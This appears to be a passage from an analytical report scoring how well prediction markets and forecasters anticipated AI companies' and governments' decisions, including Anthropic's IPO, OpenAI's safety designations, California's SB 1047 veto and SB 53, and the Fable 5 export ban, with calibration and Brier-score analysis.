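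Traders had much longer to forecast OpenAI's restructuring, but they still did badly. Kubinec reports that, before OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in 2025, they gave only a 24% chance that it would give up its non-profit structure. If the reorganisation counts as giving it up, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.58. The question's wording may explain part of the error. OpenAI had announced in May 2025 that its non-profit parent would keep control of the new company, so traders could reasonably disagree about whether it was giving up the old structure.

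The same traders overestimated the chance of a takeover. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic a 36% chance and OpenAI a 29% chance of being bought by the end of 2026. If the two takeovers were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.64 × 0.71, or about 55%. Neither company had been bought by early December 2026. Kubinec doubted these prices at the time because very few buyers could afford either company.

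Anthropic's stock market listing has the fullest record of the corporate decisions.

| Question | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic listed by 31 October 2026 | 43% (2 June), 74% (19 August) | No |
| Anthropic announcement before 1 November | Near zero for much of October | Trading began on 19 November |
| Anthropic announcement in 2026 | 75% (19 October) | Yes |
| OpenAI listed in 2026 | 33% (December 2025) | Not by early December |
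| OpenAI announcement in 2026 | 3% (19 October) | Not by early December |

The first forecast got worse as the deadline approached. Orrery shows a price of 43% in June, which scores 0.18, and Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?* (2026) shows 74% in August, which scores 0.55. Traders did not anticipate a delay in the prospectus. In early September, The Express Tribune's *Anthropic delays IPO launch* (2026), a Reuters report, said that the prospectus had been delayed until late September and that Anthropic would begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October.

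Kalshi's traders did better in October, partly because they knew about the delay. They gave a 75% chance that Anthropic's IPO would be announced in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). Several events could count as an announcement, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission declaring the registration effective or Anthropic pricing the shares. Traders were almost certain that none would happen before November, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so the 75% forecast scores 0.06.

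In early November, Polymarket showed a 9% chance that Anthropic would list by 18 November, 23% by 19 November and 68% by the end of the year. Traders therefore gave 19 November, the day it did list, a 14% chance. Spreading the 68% evenly over the remaining eight weeks would have given each day about 1%. Traders could narrow down the date because Anthropic had announced a mid-November target. The prices for 15 and 31 December were the same, so traders apparently thought that if Anthropic did not list by 15 December, it would wait until 2027.

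The remaining doubt was mostly about whether Anthropic would go ahead while AI shares were falling. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, wrote that it was "just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory". Anthropic listed anyway, so a forecaster who gave more weight to its published schedule than to market conditions would have done better. OpenAI's statements were also a good guide. Altman had said in September that a listing in 2026 did not make sense amid concerns about AI safety, and the prediction-market price for OpenAI was 3% the following month.

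### Published safety commitments

A company's decisions should be easier to forecast if it publishes safety rules and follows them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused some training, then restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first Critical model but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning. Hari reports that it initially restricted advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

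Someone who knew the framework could have predicted extra safeguards and some delay. The framework was much less useful for predicting how long the delay would last, because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough. Traders learned more about the date from the 1 September post. The price for a release before 18 September rose from 73 cents the night before to 93 cents on the morning of 2 September.

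Anthropic also followed its own rules in May 2025. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons, so it applied the stricter protections its policy required. But a few days earlier it had revised the policy, removing sophisticated insiders from the threats those protections had to stop. Someone forecasting from the older text would have correctly predicted stricter protections but overestimated how strict they would be.

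OpenAI has dropped some commitments. In July 2023 it promised that over the next four years, a team working on how to control superintelligent AI would get a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

In this handful of cases, companies mostly followed rules that applied to a model they were about to release, and were more likely to abandon promises that covered several years. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that a company has more time and more reasons to rewrite a rule that will not apply for years. Forecasters therefore need to estimate both the probability that the rule will still exist when it is due to apply and the probability that the company will then follow it. If the first is 70% and the second is 90%, the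 company has a 63% chance of keeping its promise.

### Questions nobody asked

Forecasters cannot be scored on a decision that nobody asked them about. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in response to a US government directive. Orrery (2026) lists a Polymarket contract whose description begins with this suspension, so it must have been written afterwards. The contract in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*, priced at 31% in early July, must also have been written afterwards. Neither contract can show how well traders would have forecast the suspension.

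Including such surprises might not make the average Brier score much worse, because a fair count must also include equally unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose forecasters would have given a 3% chance to each of 100 events that nobody asked about, and three of them happened. The forecasts would score 0.94 on each of the three surprises and 0.0009 on each of the other 97 events, for an average of 0.029. This average looks excellent, but the skill score is zero, and the forecasts would not have warned anyone of any of the three surprises.

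Fan and colleagues recommend reporting recall, which is the share of actual events that traders had given at least a 50% chance beforehand. Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were on the correct side of 50% in 90.4% of cases one month before resolution. But 74% of its settled yes-no contracts resolved no, so anyone who always predicted no would have been right about three-quarters of the time, with a recall of zero. For the six release contracts in the first table, recall a few weeks ahead was three out of five. Events that no contract covered should also count as misses, since nobody was warned of them.

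A fair sample would use questions written before the year begins, with the same wording for every company. They could cover whether each company will release a new flagship model in a given quarter, stop a training run for at least a week, replace its chief executive, or weaken a published safety rule. Forecasters would answer at fixed times, such as 90 days, 30 days and one day before each deadline, so that nobody could later choose the forecast that looked best. At the end of the year, independent judges would list the companies' most important decisions and count how many no question had covered.

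Researchers can't assume that market prices on AI companies' decisions are as well calibrated as prices on other subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Political prices, for example, were often too close to 50%. A correction derived from election prices could therefore make a forecast of a model release less accurate.

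The sample would also have to be large. Suppose researchers want to know whether events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time or only 60%. The standard deviation of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n), where n is the number of independent events. For the ten-point gap to equal two standard deviations, n must be 84. If five companies each make three major releases a year, and every release has a contract at that price, collecting 84 cases would take between five and six years. AI companies remove their chief executives so rarely that researchers would have to include companies in other industries.

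## How well government decisions on AI have been forecast

California's governor signs or vetoes about a thousand bills a year, so forecasters have a much better base rate for those decisions than for most choices by AI companies. The AI bill they followed most closely was SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in late August 2024. It would have required companies that spent over $100 million training an AI model to write, publish and follow a safety plan for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, one day before the deadline after which it would have become law without his signature.

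In practice, the decision was Governor Gavin Newsom's alone. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it had not done so since 1979, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gavin Newsom is vetoing 1 of every 5 bills. Here’s why* (2024).

### From a 15% base rate to a 75% forecast

Over the past decade, California governors have vetoed an average of 15% of the bills they received, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025). Forecasters who discussed SB 1047 online while it was awaiting Newsom's decision knew this figure, but many thought a veto was much more likely, with estimates including 50%, 60% and 80%. On 20 September, nine days before the veto, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17% and the bill becoming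 law unsigned at 6%. A yes-no market on the same site showed a 75% chance of a veto.

Working backwards with odds shows how much evidence these forecasts required. A 15% chance is odds of about 0.176, a 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 75% chance is odds of 3. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence must be before a veto than otherwise:

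- to reach 50%: 1 ÷ 0.176 ≈ 6
- to reach 75%: 3 ÷ 0.176 = 17

A likelihood ratio of 17 is high for political news. For example, if 68% of the bills that governors vetoed had faced opposition like that to SB 1047, the ratio would be 17 only if 4% of the bills they signed had faced it.

The bill faced strong opposition. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, who rarely if ever criticised a state bill by a fellow California Democrat. Several Democratic legislators voted no or didn't vote. On 17 September, Newsom said at a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect".

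A forecaster shouldn't count these as four separate pieces of evidence, because the companies' lobbying may partly explain how Pelosi and the legislators acted. If opposition on this scale is six times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones, it alone would justify a forecast of about a 50% chance of a veto. If governors also voice such worries three times as often about bills they go on to veto, Newsom's remark would raise the forecast to 76%. Both ratios are guesses, but neither is extreme. Some evidence pointed towards a signature, since polls favoured the bill and MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) counts 18 other AI bills that Newsom signed that year.

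Forecasters could instead have looked for a better reference class. Most of the thousand or so bills are routine, and the veto rate for bills that powerful groups oppose may be much higher. Suppose that 200 of the 1,206 bills Newsom received in 2024 were seriously contested and accounted for half of his 189 vetoes. The veto rate for contested bills would then be about 47%, and forecasters starting from that rate would need much weaker evidence to reach 75%.

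| Reference class | Veto rate | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills, past decade | 15% | 5.7 | 17 |
| Bills left until the last days of September 2024 | at most 20% | 4 | 12 |
| AI bills in 2025 | 27% | 2.7 | 8 |
| Contested bills (invented example) | 47% | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The second row is based on two veto counts. By 27 September, Newsom had vetoed 102 bills since the legislature adjourned and had about 430 left to decide, according to Jefferson Public Radio. He vetoed 189 bills that year, so at most 87 of the vetoes came later, and leaving a bill until last was only a weak sign that he would veto it. The third row uses figures from MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025), which were not available in 2024. Nobody seems to have published a veto rate for contested bills, although a researcher could calculate one from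 lobbying records and past votes.

The 75% forecast has a Brier score of 0.06, compared with 0.72 for the base rate alone. This is some evidence that knowledge of the particular case helped, but a lucky overreaction to the news would have produced the same score.

### The law that followed

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and would have applied strict standards even to their basic functions. Many of the bill's supporters thought these reasons were insincere. In the comments on Manifold's market *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one person predicted that powerful interests would get the next bill vetoed as well.

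A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. As the law firm Kilpatrick (2025) points out, SB 53 left out the 2024 proposals for compulsory outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Anyone who took the veto as proof that Newsom opposed all such laws would have been badly wrong about the narrower SB 53.

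In June 2025, Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* showed a 47% chance, with 12 traders. The market resolved yes on 4 October, so that forecast scores 0.28, slightly worse than saying 50%. The forecast covered two decisions:

P(law) = P(legislature passes a bill) × P(governor signs it, if passed)

The price of 47% alone doesn't show whether traders misjudged the legislature or Newsom. If they saw an 85% chance that Newsom would sign a bill, which is the usual rate, they gave the legislature only a 55% chance of passing one. If they saw a 50% chance of another veto, they thought the legislature was almost certain to pass a bill.

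The question's wording may also have confused forecasters. The first line of the criteria covers any law focused on "AI safety or AI regulation". That line alone would have made a yes nearly certain, since Newsom signed eight AI bills that year. But a later line requires the law to be mainly about safety, with AI laboratories and model testing as examples.

Related markets listed on the same page did no better. Traders gave New York a 24% chance of an AI safety bill in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. If the act counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.58. Traders also gave a 3% chance to HB 1709, a Texas AI bill. That bill died, but Texas enacted a revised version as HB 149 in June. The 3% forecast was very accurate for HB 1709 itself, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether Texas was about to regulate AI.

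Newsom's veto of SB 1047 did not settle California's policy either. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, he ordered state agencies to draw up AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of the bill.

### Would a court block it?

Forecasters also predicted whether a court would block SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, as State of AI describes. Two weeks later, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open posted *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025). The question would resolve yes if a court stopped California from enforcing any part of SB 53 or declared any part of it invalid. Temporary orders and some settlements also counted. By February,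 the crowd's forecast was 72%, up 13 points in a month.

The answer was almost certainly no. In mid-September, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported a watchdog group's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to. The complaint makes sense only if the law was in force. At the end of that month, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was still monitoring AI companies' compliance with state laws. A month after the deadline, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) advised California on how to implement SB 53. A narrow ruling against one clause could have escaped notice, but if there was none, the forecast scores 0.52.

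The crowd had some reason to expect a yes. In 2024, a federal judge had blocked a California law on political deepfakes within weeks of its signing. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California’s Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) reports that another court had blocked the state's child internet safety law and that California was asking an appeals court to revive it.

But these were both laws that somebody had challenged quickly. The forecast for SB 53 again had two parts:

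P(blocked in time) = P(somebody sues in time) × P(court blocks the law, if somebody sues)

To get 72%, a forecaster would need about a 90% chance of a suit and an 80% chance that it succeeds. Later cases suggest that 80% was too high. In March 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI lost its bid to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. That law is probably the closest match to SB 53, because both mainly require disclosure. In September, a court also refused to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. However, an order in April did suspend enforcement of Colorado's law on AI and discrimination.

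Courts blocked three of these five laws, at least temporarily. Even if a lawsuit were certain, that rate would justify only a 60% forecast that a court would block the law. The rate is also unreliable, because it comes from only five cases, all chosen because somebody sued. Minnesota's case also suggests that the chance of a court blocking SB 53 fell quickly after the law took effect in January, since a company that sued in the summer would have had to explain the delay.

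### Federal laws and orders

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 1%, in both August and early December 2025, that the federal government would pass a law substantively regulating AI before the end of the year. Congress passed no such law, so the forecast did very well, scoring 0.0001. This is a minor achievement, because a forecaster who knew only that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law in any earlier year would have scored nearly as well.

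A broader question is whether a U.S. federal law or executive order will place at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI in 2026. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* showed a 37% chance in early January, though only three people had traded, and 26% in early May, with 34 traders. In late July, 820 forecasters gave it 21% in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

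The passage of time explains the whole decline in the probability. A 37% chance over a full year implies a rate of about 0.039 a month. At that rate, the probability would have fallen to 26% by early May and 18% by late July. The late July forecast was slightly higher than this, so forecasters' view of the monthly chance had barely changed. Metaculus lists a "watered down" executive order among the factors that lowered the probability. Trump signed the order in June, between the second and third forecasts, and it called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models. News in favour of a yes, such as a report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a model release, seems to have offset the effect of the weak order.

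These forecasts covered only binding requirements, so none gave a probability for the June order, which contains no such requirement, or for the accord of voluntary commitments that Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September. Public forecasts of either one made beforehand are hard to find.

The question also didn't cover the strictest federal action of the year. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The restriction was binding, but the department imposed it by letter, not by law or executive order. Someone could therefore have forecast the question perfectly without expecting the government to force a leading model off the market.

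### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to FutureSearch's timeline, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a security problem with the model on 11 June. The National Security Agency and the national cyber director reviewed the matter within about a day, and the Commerce Department sent its letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the model in three calls with cabinet officials that day, according to a Business Insider report cited by Kalshi. Because the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the company switched off both models for everyone.

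No market had offered a question about such an order, but once it was public, traders could forecast how long it would last. Anthropic said on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| Polymarket contract | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government rescinds the ban by 30 June | 49% (16 June) | Yes | 0.26 |
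| US customers regain access by 30 June | 41% (24 June) | No | 0.17 |
| Access returns by 3 July | about 24% (30 June) | Yes | 0.58 |
| US customers regain access by 31 July | 91% (24 June) | Yes | 0.01 |

The first price comes from CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026), which counted 93 traders. The second comes from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026). The first two contracts had the same deadline but opposite outcomes, because the government acted on 30 June and Anthropic took another day.

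Traders were right that the ban would be short. In Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026), the prices on 24 June imply a 91% chance that access would be restored by the end of July and a 96% chance by the end of the year. Traders were much less sure of the date. The price for 30 June was 41%, which implies a 45% chance (0.41 ÷ 0.91) that access would return within six days, given that it returned by the end of July. As the end of June approached with no news, traders came to doubt an early return. The contract that expired on 3 July stood at about 24% on 30 June, then rose 75 points in a day, as Orrery shows.

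The removal of the ban was much easier to forecast than the ban itself, although the same officials made both decisions. Everyone knew the ban might be lifted, and both sides had reason to settle the matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic, according to Fortune. The government had also published no security finding that would have made the ban hard to reverse.

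### Policies that change direction

US controls on selling AI chips to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its H20 chip there, which effectively stopped sales. In May the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the H20 licences. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip.

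There seems to be no good record of public forecasts from before these announcements, so their accuracy can't be scored. The pattern would still have been useful to a forecaster. Four major changes in a year is a rate of 0.33 a month, which implies an 86% chance of at least one more in the next six months. The rate doesn't give the direction of the next change, which is what companies planning their sales mostly care about. But it is a reason to be wary of the usual rule of favouring the status quo, which would have failed four times in a year.

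Even a date written into law can change. The main rules for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act, which cover systems such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, after companies asked for a delay, a European Commission spokesperson said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules by up to 16 months.

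A forecaster who relied on the statute and the July statement would have missed the Commission's change of mind, but the companies' lobbying was public and the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. There is again no clear record of what forecasters expected that summer. Forecasting became easier once the Commission had published its proposal, because the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree and would debate it in the open.

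### Presidents and military force

Heads of state give the least notice when they order attacks. Suspected insiders could still bet on the attack on Iran when prices implied only a 17% chance of it, and on Nicolás Maduro's removal when prices implied about an 8% chance.

These prices probably make forecasters look worse than they were, because researchers found them by investigating people who had won suspicious bets. On days when traders gave an attack a 17% chance and nothing happened, there were no such winners to investigate. If there were five such days for every day at that price when an attack followed, the price was well calibrated. To check this, researchers would need to collect every contract on a possible attack, including attacks that never happened.

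### Does constraint make decisions easier to forecast?

If rules and procedures make decisions predictable, forecasts of court decisions should be the most accurate, followed by forecasts of decisions by legislatures, agencies and single leaders. The table lists six of the cases in that order. The notice column gives the approximate time from when the decision became a public issue to the outcome or deadline.

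| Decision | Who decides | Public notice | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block SB 53 | Court | 10 months | 72% | Almost certainly no | 0.52 |
| Regulate AI in 2025 | Congress | about a year | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| Pass a California AI safety law | Legislature and governor | about 8 months | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| Lift the ban on Anthropic's models | Agency | 18 days | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
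| Veto SB 1047 | Governor | 1 month | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Attack Iran | President | none | 17% | Yes | 0.69 |

The average score is 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. Accuracy barely follows the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases:

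ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 28) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.20

Ranking the cases by notice gives a higher correlation, 0.49, but with only six cases a correlation normally has to reach about 0.89 to count as significant. The results also depend heavily on the easy question about Congress. Without it, the correlations fall to 0 for constraint and 0.1 for notice. Some forecasts were also made much closer to the outcome than others, which should have helped the Iran forecast most and the court forecast least.

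Other evidence fits the order better at its extremes. Traders have predicted the Federal Reserve's rate decisions almost perfectly the day before, and crowds have predicted most Supreme Court rulings correctly. Both bodies meet on schedule to decide publicly known questions.

The SB 53 forecast was different because no court could act until somebody sued. Classing it as a forecast of a court decision overstates how constrained the outcome was, because a judge has to follow precedent but a company can choose freely whether and when to sue. Classing Newsom's decision on SB 1047 as a free choice understates the constraint, because he could choose either way but had to act on a known bill by a known date. A better ranking would count every free choice needed for a forecast to resolve yes, including the choice to start the process, and record whether anything forced a decision by the deadline.

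## How the same forecasters do on decisions and on trends

Forecasts of vetoes, release dates and benchmark scores have mostly come from different people on different sites. If the veto forecasts score worse, the reason may only be that worse forecasters made them. A fairer comparison gives the same people, models or markets questions about both decisions and trends. Several sources allow this comparison, but none was designed for it, so a reader has to sort their questions into the two kinds.

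### One survey with both kinds of question

The survey of 2025 predictions, run by the website AI Digest, asked the same people to forecast five benchmark scores, two other quantities and four of OpenAI's own risk ratings. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less.

Epoch AI lists the median forecasts and the actual results for the seven quantities. The last column of the table shows the error of the median forecast as a percentage of the error from assuming no change. A perfect forecast gets 0%, and a forecast with the same error as assuming no change gets 100%.

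| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Error compared with "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
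| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 56% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 790% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The programming forecast looks poor partly because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score from 55% to 71.7% around the time people were answering, which left little room for further change. The error is only 27% when measured from 55%.

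Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date because its OpenAI part came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the correct figure would still have left many forecasts too low. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, while actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

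Their forecast of public concern was much worse than assuming no change. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public issue within the year. Public opinion is as trend-driven as a mathematics score, since it combines the views of millions of people, yet the same forecasters predicted the mathematics score almost perfectly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to forecasters having much better data on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the wider world.

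The risk ratings are the closest thing in the survey to decisions, because OpenAI both tests its models and decides how to rate them. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. (The question on the fourth rating, persuasion, had no answer.)

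The largest error behind the 0.26 came from misjudging what models could do rather than how OpenAI would decide. It was on chemical and biological risks, where many respondents argued that a model was unlikely to help experts invent new threats. They may have been right, but OpenAI's rules also called for a higher rating if a model gave real help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon a model could do that. The reverse happened on Cybench, where part of the error in forecasting model performance came from guessing that companies would hide high scores.

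Three ratings by one company in one year are also very few data points, and forecasts of them are not scored on the same scale as the benchmark forecasts. A Brier score of 0.26 cannot be ranked against a 20-point error in predicting a test score.

### Yes-or-no questions and numerical questions

The forecasting site Metaculus dealt with the problem of scale in a review of its AI record from around 2023. It scored 64 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and 88 numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities. A numerical forecast implies a probability that the result will fall below any given threshold. CRPS treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the Brier scores:

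CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[result ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result is at most x. The bracket equals 1 if the result is at most x and 0 otherwise, and x runs over the allowed range, rescaled to go from 0 to 1.

| Type of question | Crowd's score | Baseline's score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (64) | 0.207 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 17% |
| Numerical (88) | 0.096 | 0.172 (probability spread evenly) | 44% |

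The crowd apparently had more than twice as much skill on numerical questions as on yes-or-no ones. This isn't necessarily good evidence that decisions are harder to forecast than trends, because yes-or-no questions can also be about trends, such as whether a benchmark score will pass 90%. Metaculus lists AI capabilities, funding, new laws, company strategies and export bans among the subjects, but doesn't give separate scores for them.

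The baselines also differ in how hard they are to beat. The even-spread baseline depends on the range the question's writer chose. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the middle half of the range and the result falls exactly in the middle. The forecaster's CRPS is half the baseline's, so the skill is 50%. If the writer had made the range twice as wide by adding values that nobody thought possible, the same forecast would have had a skill of 75%.

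The yes-or-no baseline may have been too easy to beat as well. If 35% of those questions resolved yes, for example, forecasting 35% for all of them would have scored 0.2275, and the crowd's skill would fall from 17% to 9%. Metaculus simulated the outcomes and found that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the score doesn't show that the crowd was bad at these questions.

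### Language models on politics and economics

Lu compared accuracy by subject, giving 12 language models the same news summaries and asking them 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, had a Brier score of 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. Every model except GPT-4o mini, the weakest, did better on politics. These models are now old, but a comparison using newer ones would be just as hard to interpret.

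The difference for o3 is well within the range of chance. Its overall score has a standard error of about 0.01, which implies that its scores on single questions vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Politics and economics had a little over 80 questions each, so the standard error of the difference between them is roughly:

√(0.2² ÷ 80 + 0.2² ÷ 80) ≈ 0.03

The observed difference is 0.015, half of that. The agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions with the same news, so if the political questions happened to be easy, they were easy for every model.

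The questions also differed in form. The economics questions often divided one number into several ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%. Exactly one of these three resolves yes, so a forecaster who always said one-third would score 0.222. Political questions often concern unlikely events. If 15% of them resolved yes (an invented figure), a forecaster who always said 15% would score 0.1275. Against those baselines, o3 would have a skill of 39% on economics and only 6% on politics. Adjusting for base rates could therefore easily reverse the ranking.

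These subjects also mix decisions with trends. The political questions included when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate, which the two campaigns could decide, and whether a candidate's poll ratings would be above a certain level, which depends on many voters. The economics questions included whether particular companies would file for bankruptcy, as well as questions about unemployment and inflation.

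### Political prices too close to 50%

Prediction markets provide far more data. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time to the deadline, it fits a line that relates the price to what happened:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of the price

If prices are well calibrated, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The intercept is positive if events happen more often than prices imply, and negative if they happen less often.

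For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the deadline, the slope is 1.83. If the intercept is zero, the corrected odds are the price's odds raised to the power of 1.83. A price of 70 cents has odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or 2.33:

2.33^1.83 ≈ 4.7, and 4.7 ÷ 5.7 ≈ 83%

A political contract at 70 cents therefore implied a probability of about 83%, and by symmetry one at 30 cents implied about 17%. If the intercept were −0.5, the 70-cent contract would imply only 74%. A method that doesn't assume this formula gives similar results for all time periods combined. Political contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, compared with 69% for weather contracts at the same price.

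This kind of error is different from a lack of information. Suppose half of a set of events each have an 83% chance of happening and the other half each have a 17% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 70% for the likely events and 30% for the unlikely ones is badly calibrated, but scores 0.158. Anyone with the second forecaster's past record can correct those forecasts to 83% and 17%, which improves the score to 0.141, but no such correction can improve the first forecaster's score.

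The Brier score can be split to measure the two separately:

Brier score = miscalibration − information + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the prices and the actual frequencies. Information measures how well the prices separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. The skill score is information minus miscalibration, all divided by uncertainty. The table applies this formula to the study's figures for Kalshi.

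| Subject | Brier score | Miscalibration | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 51% |
| Entertainment | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 35% |
| Finance | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 35% |
| Crypto | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 30% |
| Sports | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 25% |
| Weather | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 25% |

Prices on political questions were the worst calibrated of any subject, but they were also the best at distinguishing questions that resolved yes from those that resolved no. Calibration alone therefore understates how well traders forecast politics.

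Neither finding is strong evidence about how well forecasters predict discretionary decisions. The politics category mixes elections with government policy, and an election result is the sum of millions of votes, which makes it more like a trend. The figures also count every contract traded, so a few heavily traded elections can largely determine them. The finance category, on the other hand, includes central banks' interest-rate decisions.

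Contracts on the Trump administration's actions are closer to the decisions that matter for AI policy. Their slopes ranged from 0.54 to 1.64, depending on the time left, while those for Electoral College contracts ranged from 1.53 to 2.87. With a zero intercept, a 70-cent price on an administration contract could mean a probability anywhere from 61% to 80%. Some of that spread is noise, because many trades concern the same event. The study estimates that about half of the variation among all its slopes comes from estimation error.

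### Published predictions

Several well-known sets of AI predictions also cover both decisions and trends. Most give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, but reviewers have judged whether the predictions came true.

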